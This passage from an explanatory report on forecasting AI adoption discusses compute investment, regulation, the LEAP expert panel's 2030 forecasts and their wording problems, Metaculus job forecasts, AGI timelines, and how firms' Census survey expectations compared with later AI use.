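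Investment in data centres lowers costs by adding capacity. TechInformed, citing a Federal Reserve note, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had $412 billion in capital expenditure in 2025, about 1.31 percent of US output. The total is well documented, but it covers everything these companies build and buy, and it is uncertain how much of it will lower the price of AI for ordinary customers.

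Spending on AI shows only what investors expect, though people often cite it as proof that AI is becoming part of the economy. A company pays for a data centre before customers use it, and may use much of the capacity to train models. The spending is still counted if demand falls short. Esposito and Zhang report that private AI investment in the United States rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, a factor of 2.6. The share of work hours in which AI assists rose more slowly, by a factor of about 1.5 in the year and a half to spring 2026. Investors may be right, and spare capacity would make AI cheaper even if they were wrong, but evidence of integration has to come from the firms and workers who use AI.

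Limits on electricity have the opposite effect, because a data centre without a grid connection adds no capacity. Esposito and Zhang's model includes an elasticity of supply, which measures how readily providers offer more compute when the price rises. With existing infrastructure and an elasticity of 4, the price has to rise by 19 percent to double the supply of compute. With an elasticity of 0.25, it has to rise sixteenfold. After 15 years, AI has raised consumption by 8.0 percent in the first case and 5.7 percent in the second. The researchers chose these elasticities to test the model rather than estimating them, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is unknown.

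### What changes the cost of checking

More reliable models increase adoption by reducing failed attempts and review time. Reliability is probably the most important term in the formula for skilled work, and one of the worst measured. No national survey records how long people spend checking AI's output. Company data can mislead because firms may check less even when the work hasn't become more reliable. For example, human review at the software company may have fallen because the code improved or because there were too few reviewers for the volume.

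Regulation often sets a minimum amount of checking. Suppose AI's work on the $40 task needs 0.1 hours of checking, but the law requires a professional to spend half an hour on every result. This raises the cost from $9 to $25. The rule roughly halves the saving but doesn't stop adoption, because AI is still cheaper than working by hand. A ban, such as California's on driverless Waymos on freeways, prevents adoption whatever the cost. Approval procedures add to the set-up cost, which matters most for small firms and rare uses.

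Rules can also speed up adoption. A hospital may be more willing to buy software once a regulator has accepted the evidence for it and settled who is responsible for mistakes. Laws have clear dates and texts, so they're easy to list, but estimating their effect requires comparing places that have a rule with similar places that don't.

In 2026, some AI laboratories affected adoption in a new way by pausing training and withholding models they had planned to release. Customers could keep using the models they already had, so current tasks didn't become more expensive, but the improvement that would have made more tasks worth giving to AI was delayed. In METR's pilot on speeding up training code, people worked 1.8 times as fast with the newer model as with the older one, which gives some idea of how much one improvement can help.

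The effect on use is therefore probably downwards, but nobody has measured it, and the main surveys don't record which model people have. A six-month delay in better models would delay adoption by about six months if capability were the only thing limiting firms' use, and by less if firms are still learning to use the models they have. Either delay is small compared with the difference of nearly four years between assuming a ceiling of 100 percent and assuming one of 20 percent.

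## What expert panels and forecasting platforms predict

Forecasters who fit a curve to early adoption data have to choose its ceiling themselves. Another approach is to ask well-informed people what they expect. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to do this. The panel's median expert expects generative AI to assist in 18 percent of US work hours in 2030, which was the target in the worked example.

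### From a vague question to a score

A forecast can be scored only if it specifies a measure, a date, a source of data and a rule for ambiguous cases. The question "Will AI transform office work by 2030?" gives only a date. Two people could give opposite answers to it, agree in 2030 about everything that had happened, and both claim to have been right.

LEAP asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) takes its starting value of 4.1 percent, for November 2024, from Bick and colleagues' survey. The same survey is the obvious source for the 2030 answer, but the question still needs a rule for which quarter counts and whether to use the midpoint of the survey's range, which was 1.6 to 6.6 percent for the starting value.

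The rule for deciding a forecast question can also conflict with the everyday meaning of its words. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a later round in which panelists forecast when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models, though most people would probably call it a restriction.

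For numerical questions such as the one on work hours, LEAP asks for a median and for the 25th and 75th percentiles. A forecaster who gives 9 percent as the 25th percentile sees one chance in four that the result will be lower than that. One standard way to score such an answer, where p is 0.25 for the 25th percentile and 0.5 for the median, is

penalty = p × (result − forecast) if the result is higher than the forecast

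penalty = (1 − p) × (forecast − result) if the result is lower

If a forecaster gives a median of 18 percent and a 25th percentile of 9 percent, and the result is 12 percent, the penalty is 0.5 × 6, or 3 points, for the median and 0.25 × 3, or 0.75 points, for the 25th percentile. A rival who had given 11 and 8 percent would receive penalties of only 0.5 and 1. Under this rule, forecasters get the lowest penalty on average by stating what they really believe.

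A forecasting question with a clear answer may still miss part of what people want to know. In an office where people work 100 hours, 20 of them with AI's help, agents might take over 15 of those 20 hours entirely. People would then work 85 hours and use AI in five of them. The assisted share would fall from 20 percent to about 6, although the office would rely on AI far more. A low result in 2030 could therefore mean either that AI had spread slowly or that people had delegated a lot of work to it.

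### LEAP's forecasts of adoption

The panel that Murphy and colleagues describe has 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult. Its *Introducing LEAP* adds that 20 of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

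Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament. The members of the public are mostly people who were especially engaged in earlier studies, and the institute reweights their answers to match the population.

Participants also explain their forecasts in writing, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Narayanan, who expects AI to spread over decades, co-wrote the paper.

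The first three surveys, in 2025, included several measures of adoption.

| What the question measures | Starting value | Median expert forecast for 2030 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 18% | 4.4 times |
| US electricity used to train and run AI | 1% | 7% | 7 times |
| Adults who use AI for companionship or emotional support every day | 6% | 15% | 2.5 times |
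| US ride-hailing trips in driverless vehicles | 0.27% | 20% | 74 times |
| Papers in physics, materials science and medicine that engage with AI | 3% | 30% | 10 times |

The forecast for driverless trips is the boldest. For it to come true, the share would have to double about once a year for six years from its value in the last quarter of 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster expected only 8 percent by 2030, and the median member of the public 12 percent. The question about driverless trips is also the only one of the five in which AI does nearly the whole job by definition, so it is more informative about delegation than the others.

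The question about companions measures integration into private life, which surveys of firms leave out. Experts expect the share of adults who use AI for companionship every day to double again, to 30 percent, by 2040. They also expect AI to use 12 percent of US electricity in 2040, but electricity is a weaker measure of adoption because a company can use a lot of power to train a model before anyone uses it.

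### The spread behind the 18 percent

The 18 percent figure is the median of the experts' median forecasts, and most experts were far from certain. The median of their 25th-percentile forecasts was 9 percent, which Murphy and colleagues interpret as a 75 percent chance that AI will assist in at least 9 percent of work hours. The median member of the public expected 10 percent.

Across all the questions that let panelists express uncertainty, 49 percent of the variation came from individual experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and 51 percent from disagreement between experts. For example, suppose one expert thinks 8 and 16 percent are equally likely, and another thinks 16 and 24 percent are equally likely. Each expert's two values are 4 points from that expert's average. The two averages, 12 and 20, are also 4 points from the joint average of 16, so uncertainty and disagreement contribute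 equally to the total variation. Asking more experts like these would give a more precise estimate of the average forecast, but wouldn't reduce each expert's uncertainty.

The experts' forecasts differed little by profession. The institute compared the four groups of experts on each question about AI progress and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. The panel's results therefore don't depend much on its mix of economists and engineers. The agreement is only weak evidence that the forecasts are right, since all four groups saw the same background information.

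When the panelists made their forecasts, LEAP incorrectly told them that AI assisted in about 2 percent of work hours, a figure from an early version of the survey paper by Bick and colleagues. The 4.1 percent figure comes from their revised estimates. The published comparison of 4.1 percent with the forecast of 18 percent therefore shows a 4.4-fold increase, although the panelists thought they were forecasting a ninefold increase.

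It is hard to say what the experts would have answered if they had been given the right figure. An expert who expected use to grow ninefold would have said 37 percent, while one who expected a rise of 16 points would have said 20. One who ignored the figure and pictured an office in 2030 might still have said 18. The mistake probably lowered the forecasts, if it affected them at all, so their 18 percent is only a rough estimate.

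Employers expect a much larger number, with AI deployed in 79 percent of roles by 2032, according to IT-Online's *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (2026). The figure comes from the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), which surveyed more than 1,500 employers in 55 economies. They have over 24 million workers in total, or about 16,000 each on average, and large firms already use AI more than small ones.

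The employers' forecast of 79 percent of roles is compatible with LEAP's forecast of 18 percent of hours, because the first is about how many kinds of job AI will reach and the second is about how much of the working day it will assist with. If AI assisted in 23 percent of the hours in 79 percent of roles, and every role had the same number of hours, it would assist in 18 percent of all hours. Employers know their own plans but not whether those plans will work, and they expect AI to bring productivity gains in only a little over half of roles.

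### Changes in expected impact

LEAP has published little that shows whether experts have changed their minds about AI adoption. It has, however, repeated a question about AI's overall effect on society by 2040, which panelists rate on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at level 10.

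The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers the same people gave in the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026.

| Group | Average level in 2025 | Average level in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The averages rose, but about three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Another 15 percent moved up by more than one level, and 11 percent moved down by more than one. Experts' opinions became more concentrated, with the share who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rising from 38 to 53 percent.

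This is modest evidence that informed people take AI more seriously than they did in 2025. It is weaker evidence of how widely they think people will use it, because a panelist might give AI a higher level for its effects on science or warfare. The steps on the scale also have no fixed size, so a rise of 0.2 can't be converted into a change in adoption.

The following round, in May and June 2026, focused on catastrophes, cybercrime and other risks. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block an AI release on safety grounds by 2028, rising to 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. Firms could presumably keep using older models after a block, so it would delay improvements more than it reduced existing use. The institute said the next round would cover AI's benefits.

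### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP's most widely criticised result came from a question about three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it outcompetes any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in weeks. The moderate scenario lies between them. All three describe what AI can do. According to the panelists' instructions, regulation or slow integration might prevent people from using it.

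The institute originally announced that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress and a 28 percent chance of slow progress. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that panelists had to pick the scenario that best matched the future, so choosing "rapid" didn't mean they expected everything in its description to come true.

The second, more serious problem was that the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, and a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one expert is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" and that most of the rest will choose "moderate". She answers 23 but sees no chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. Another expert sees a 20 percent chance of progress so fast that 95 percent of the panel will choose "rapid", and otherwise expects only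 5 percent to choose it. His answer is 0.20 × 95 + 0.80 × 5, which is also 23, so the answers alone don't show that the two forecasts differ.

A LEAP researcher at first agreed to add the words "best matching" but defended calling the results probabilities. He argued that asking people to predict the panel's later verdict lets researchers reward accuracy when no official statistic will settle the question. The Forecasting Research Institute records that it then changed the wording in both the report and the announcement, which now give 23 percent as the expected share of panelists.

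The critics were right, and the correction matters for anyone who has quoted the 23 percent as the experts' odds of rapid progress. It doesn't affect the forecasts in the table of adoption measures, because those questions asked panelists for a percentage of hours or trips.

Another complaint came from Good Judgment, which sells the services of superforecasters and so has an interest in the subject. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that a LEAP blog post about AI's own forecasting ability left out nuance from the full report. Both disputes are reasons to check a LEAP figure against the wording of its question before relying on a summary.

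### Why economists expect ordinary growth

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports a separate survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists put a 47 percent probability on moderate AI progress by 2030 and 14 percent on rapid progress, 61 percent in total. The AI experts' total was 62 percent.

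As described, even moderate progress would be a large advance, including AI that completes programming tasks that take a person five days, runs laboratories with some human help and manages complex business roles. Yet most of the economists' forecasts for the economy stayed near past trends.

| | Median economist, all scenarios considered | Median economist, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
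| Annual growth in output | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| US output in 2050 | $43.7 trillion | $54.7 trillion |
| Adults in the labour force in 2050 | 58% | 55% |

The labour force forecast is the exception, because the economists expect a big change in who works even if output grows at an ordinary pace. In 2025, 62.6 percent of adults had a job or were looking for one, and the Congressional Budget Office expects about 62.2 percent in 2050. A fall to 58 percent would return the country to a level last recorded in the 1960s.

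Slow diffusion was one of the main reasons they gave. Electrification, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity after they came into wide use, and some economists expect the same of AI. They also expect smaller gains where work still has to wait for people, as software companies have found with code review. In the meantime, firms are spending money on computing and data centres, which adds little to output until the firms learn to use them well.

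Other economists put more weight on physical limits, because power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build, however good the software is. A third group expected ageing, lower immigration, trade wars and political instability to cancel out some of what AI adds.

This last argument implies that we can't infer from the 2.5 percent growth forecast how widely AI will be used. If AI added a full percentage point to growth and an ageing population offset most of that gain, the economy would grow at about its usual rate even with AI in use throughout it.

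The rapid scenario better shows how much the economists think diffusion matters. In it, by 2030 AI can run a company as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can do nearly all household and factory work. The median economist still expects growth of only 3.5 percent a year, a rate the United States last averaged over a decade between 1992 and 2001. The economists evidently doubt that firms could put such abilities to use quickly, or that the rest of the economy could keep up.

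Respondents are uncertain about growth in the rapid scenario, with an 80 percent range for 2050 that runs from 1 to 7 percent. Those with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs, which would create new products as well as cheaper ways to make old ones. The disagreement is partly about where AI's benefits will come from. Gains from reorganising millions of firms have to arrive slowly, but a major discovery might need only a few laboratories to adopt AI.

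### Metaculus on jobs and hours

Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from its registered users, forecasts the effects of AI on American work up to 2035. Its users expect total employment to fall by about 3 percent, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3 percent. They expect the occupations most exposed to AI to shrink by 17.2 percent and the least exposed to grow by 4.6 percent. They also expect unemployment among graduates of four-year colleges to rise from 6 to 12 percent.

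They also expect the average working week to fall from 38 hours to 34. If both forecasts are right, total hours worked would fall by about 13 percent (0.97 × 34/38 is 0.87), much more than employment alone. Some forecasters think even this would understate the drop in work, because people whose work AI has sped up may stay at their desks and do less, which Metaculus calls "dark leisure".

These forecasts cover AI's effects and don't give an adoption rate. Employment could fall by 3 percent if a few industries automated heavily while the rest barely used AI, or hold steady if everyone used AI and firms hired people for new work. LEAP's experts expected white-collar employment to grow by 2 percent by 2030, compared with 6.8 percent if past trends continued. They too expect AI to hold back hiring, but much less than Metaculus's users expect in the most exposed jobs.

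Forecasters on Metaculus also disagree with one another. Ľuboš Saloky expects employment to fall by about 11 percent when people who have given up looking for work are counted. Patrick Molgaard expects slower change, citing workers who process photographic film. Their work was effectively obsolete by 2010, but their number took another five years to halve.

That example supports a delay of years rather than decades. Film processing also ended in an unusually simple way, because customers stopped bringing in film. A hospital or court that adopts AI still has patients or cases, and has to decide which parts of the work people should keep doing.

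### How wording moves the date of human-level AI

Forecasts of human-level AI attract more attention than any of these, and small changes in the wording of the question can shift them by decades. The clearest example is the gap between the forecasts for tasks and those for occupations in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, which the research group AI Impacts ran.

| What machines would be able to do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
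|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation, fully | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

An occupation is a set of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and the two 50 percent dates should be close together. In a single year, the forecast dates moved earlier by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which may explain this shift but doesn't explain the gap between the two dates.

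LEAP's spring 2026 survey used a third wording, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as human labour. This standard is easier in almost every respect than doing every task better and more cheaply, because it excludes physical work and allows for some failures and a higher price. Yet the experts' median year was 2050, three years later than the AI Impacts date for every task.

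The two surveys had different respondents, and LEAP's question also requires most of its panel to agree that AGI has arrived. Even so, an easier target should not have a later date if both groups had stable views and had thought through the definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute describes AGI differently in a footnote to its post, as a system that beats top human performance on most non-physical work.

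The 2050 date also assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. Since 2050 is the median year under that assumption, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. It reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s, judging by the panel's 75 percent date of 2065.

The panel may be too cautious about what AI can do. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability. METR had measured a model at just over three hours before the survey closed.

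People who run AI companies have given much earlier dates. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses the best human programmers in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group's median dates were somewhat later.

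All of these are forecasts of capability, and they leave open how long organisations would take to adopt such systems.

Elon Musk's prediction goes further than the others because it is also about adoption. In August 2025, when a user of his social network wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, he replied, "Your estimates are about right." For that to happen by 2030, companies would have to build enough robots for every kind of physical work, and governments would have to permit machines to do everything from surgery to policing. That same year, LEAP's median expert expected people to do 82 percent of their work hours in 2030 without help from generative AI.

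## How accurate adoption forecasts have been

Most forecasts of AI adoption are for 2030 or later, so nobody can score them yet. The best record of forecasts whose target dates have passed is in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), in which firms report whether they use AI and whether they expect to be using it within six months.

### Firms' plans and what they did

*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper by Highfill and Samuels, compares these expectations with the AI use firms reported six months later. Between 2023 and 2026, adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and most recently close to what they expected. *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, a summary by the authors' employer, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts the average error at less than two percentage points, with wide variation between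 industries. Two points is a large error for the early years, since fewer than 4 percent of firms used AI when the BTOS began asking about it.

TechInformed reports the paper's figures for the start and end of the period. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent reported using it in the second quarter of 2026.

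Other published BTOS figures fill in some of the time between and add a later test.

| When firms answered | Expected to use AI within six months | Use about six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 6.5% | about 5% |
| Start of 2025 | about 9% | about 9% |
| Early autumn 2025 | about 14% | unknown, because the question changed |
| End of 2025 | 20–21% | just over 21% |
| Early April 2026 | 20–23% | 24.6% |

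The first expectation comes from the Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023). A rise from 3.8 to 6.5 percent would be growth of 71 percent, far more than the "over a quarter" that TechInformed reports. Highfill and Samuels probably weighted or grouped the answers differently. Firms overestimated growth on either calculation. The 5 percent is a rough estimate between 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 and about 5.7 percent that September.

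The survey's wording changed in November 2025, so about six months of forecasts can't be reliably compared with later results. Firms that answered in September 2025 were predicting their use under the narrow question, but by March 2026 the survey was asking the broader one. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) reports final readings under the old wording of about 10 percent for use and 14 percent for planned use. The next spring, about 20 percent of firms reported using AI. Most of the difference between that figure and the 14 percent came from the new question, so it doesn't show that firms had badly underestimated their future use.

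The missing months would have been a hard test, because firms expected adoption to rise four points in half a year, after a rise of about four points in the whole previous year.

The comparison at the end of 2025 is valid because both answers use the new wording, but it was an easy test. Adding half a year's growth at the old pace to the 18 percent of firms then using AI would have given 20 percent, almost exactly what the firms predicted. Highfill and Samuels think businesses may be learning to judge where they can use AI, but they want a longer data series before relying on that. Steadier growth would also have made the forecasts look better, even if businesses had learned nothing.

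It would be better evidence of foresight if firms had predicted a change in the pace of adoption. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, argues that they did, because expected use began to climb faster in August 2024 and actual use sped up about six months later. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* fits two straight lines to the same series and finds that growth in actual use rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around 25 August 2024. If that date is right, expected and actual use sped up together, so firms' expectations gave no warning. Poleg calls the date exploratory, and the data are noisy enough that either account could be right.

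An accurate forecast of the national total also doesn't mean that individual firms predicted well. If 50 firms in every 1,000 planned to start using AI and didn't, while another 50 started without planning to, the total would be exactly right. The errors are easier to see by industry, and TechInformed reports that professional services and finance both underestimated their own growth in AI use up to the spring of 2026.

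AI use in early October 2026 was above the range that firms had forecast in Census Bureau surveys between December and May. In early May, about 42 percent of information firms and 39 percent of finance firms expected to be using AI within six months. These forecasts will be harder to judge because by November the survey question referred to "Super Intelligence", and more firms were answering that they didn't know.

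Highfill and Samuels also tested whether early adopters' hopes were met, by comparing the reasons firms gave for adopting AI in 2016–2018 with later data on output and productivity in each industry. Productivity later grew relatively faster in industries where expanding the range of goods or services was a relatively strong motive. In industries where firms wanted to automate labour, labour's contribution to output growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount, though these industries used more capital and bought in fewer services. These tests are weak because few firms used AI then, so an industry's totals mostly reflect the firms that didn't.

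Outside observers can misjudge the same survey. In late 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* described business adoption as flat and estimated that the employment-weighted rate had fallen one percentage point to 11 percent, with a sharp drop among firms with more than 250 employees. Under the survey's new wording, use among firms of that size was 37 percent in spring 2026 and averaged about 41 percent over the six rounds to early October. The dip may have been real, but it did not predict the following year's adoption well.

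### An early check on LEAP's 18 percent

Murphy and colleagues report that the LEAP panel's median forecast for 2030 was 18 percent of work hours. The panel's medians for 2025 and 2027 were reportedly 4 percent and 8 percent. The 2025 and 2027 figures are less well documented, so the check below is provisional.

If both figures are for the end of the year, a straight line between them passes through about 4.8 percent in mid-May 2026. The survey figure for that quarter, from the FRED Blog, is 6.3 percent. Without adjusting the baseline, AI use looks well ahead of the forecast. Adjusting it changes the result, because LEAP had told the panelists that the share in late 2024 was about 2 percent, when the revised estimate was 4.1 percent.

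| | Panel's path | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work hours, spring 2026 | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| Rise since late 2024 | 2.8 points | 2.2 points |
| Growth since late 2024 | 2.4 times | 1.5 times |

AI assisted in more work hours than the panel expected, but its use grew less than expected. Use may not stay above the panel's forecast, because a straight line through the forecasts reaches 5.3 percent of work hours in August 2026, the same as Harvard University's lower figure for that month.

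These results are weak evidence about 2030, because most of the growth in the forecast comes after 2027. The forecast rises from 8 percent at the end of 2027 to 18 percent three years later, or 3.3 points a year, while the survey has recorded about 1.5. If the share keeps adding 1.5 points a year from the spring of 2026, it will reach about 13 percent at the end of 2030. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach 24 percent. Starting from the August figure, and using the slower percentage growth it implies, gives only 10 percent. The data so far make it unlikely that use stalled in 2024, but the panel's forecast for 2030 could still prove far too low or far too high.

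### Deployment that came later than predicted

At a Toronto conference in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2026, ten years later, large numbers of radiologists still read scans. Deena Mousa wrote in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that US training programmes in diagnostic radiology had offered a record 1,208 places that year.

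Hinton was partly right about what software would be able to do. In 2020, McKinney and colleagues reported in *Nature* that an AI system had outperformed six radiologists at reading mammograms. But he was wrong to infer from progress in reading images that hospitals would need fewer people. Dhanoa and colleagues timed radiologists in Vancouver for a 2013 study and found that they spent about 36 percent of their working time interpreting images. The Swedish screening trial described earlier cut the number of readings by 44 percent. If a department made the same cut across all its image reading, and reading time fell in proportion, it would free about 16 percent of its radiologists' time. Doctors could easily use up that time by ordering more scans. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but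 not the direction.

Also in 2016, John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted in his essay *The Third Transportation Revolution* that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In 2021, the forecast's target year, Lyft sold its self-driving division to a Toyota subsidiary. At the end of 2024, driverless cars still made only 0.27 percent of US ride-hailing trips.

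Waymo opened a driverless car service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, before Zimmer's deadline. He underestimated how much work would remain after that, in getting permits and adding vehicles. If each car gave as many rides as Waymo's did in the spring of 2026, a company with ten million rides a week would need about 30,000 cars to provide half of them, ten times as many as Waymo had. Zimmer also had a commercial reason for optimism, because driverless cars would save Lyft the cost of drivers.

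### Test scores that came sooner than predicted

Forecasts of benchmark scores, by contrast, have recently been too low. In late 2025 LEAP asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

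According to a comment beneath the post, the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33 percent means five solved. Earlier models had already solved three between them. The experts' forecast of 14 percent for 2026 amounts to about two problems. The experts were still wrong by years, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence of how far off they were.

In an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI progress on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Before the later survey closed, AI had come close to the experts' end-of-2026 forecast, mentioned earlier, for the length of software tasks it could complete. The institute reports that the best result was only 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and that superforecasters and the public expected about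 as much progress as the experts did.

### Why both errors can occur together

How soon a technology is widely used depends on when it works and how long people then take to adopt it. Suppose a forecaster predicts widespread use of AI for a job in year 11, because she expects AI to be able to do the job in year 10 and employers to adopt it within another year. If AI can do the job in year 4 but adoption takes 20 more years, widespread use comes in year 24. Her forecast was six years too late for the capability and 13 years too early for widespread use.

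Benchmarks also leave out much of what delays adoption. A test supplies all the necessary information and scores each answer separately, while a job often consists of many steps that depend on one another. If a system gets each step right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, it completes ten steps correctly only 35 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. The last few points on a test can therefore matter more to an employer than the first fifty. Higher scores also don't determine who is liable for the remaining mistakes.

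The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed economists and AI experts and found that they disagreed about the economy mainly because they expected different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Better benchmark forecasts would therefore not resolve most of that disagreement.

The errors also came from different people. Hinton and Zimmer made confident public statements about technologies they worked on or hoped to profit from, while LEAP's panelists answered detailed questions for researchers who would score them. The two groups' opposite errors therefore don't show that the same forecasters are too cautious about capability and too bold about adoption.

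### Too few forecasts to judge

A manager asked about the next six months can look at the budget and the software contracts already signed. Neither helps much in predicting 2045, when many of the firms will have closed and others will be using products not yet invented. Also, if firms overestimated growth by one percentage point every half-year, the error would be hard to notice in the BTOS comparison but would add up to 40 points over 20 years.

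There is little evidence of how accurate even short-range forecasts have been. Three years of BTOS answers cover at most six separate half-years, and the change in wording spoiled one of them. LEAP's forecast of work hours is a single question that won't resolve for years.

The famous failures can't make up for this shortage, because people remember them for being wrong. Different examples would suggest that forecasters expect too little adoption. In the early 1980s, the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T to expect about 900,000 mobile phones in use worldwide by the end of the century, according to a 1999 article in *The Economist*. By 1999, that many new subscribers were joining every three days. A fair estimate of the usual error would need a list of forecasts compiled before the outcomes were known. LEAP's questions about 2030 are one such list, though most of its adoption questions cover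 only the United States.
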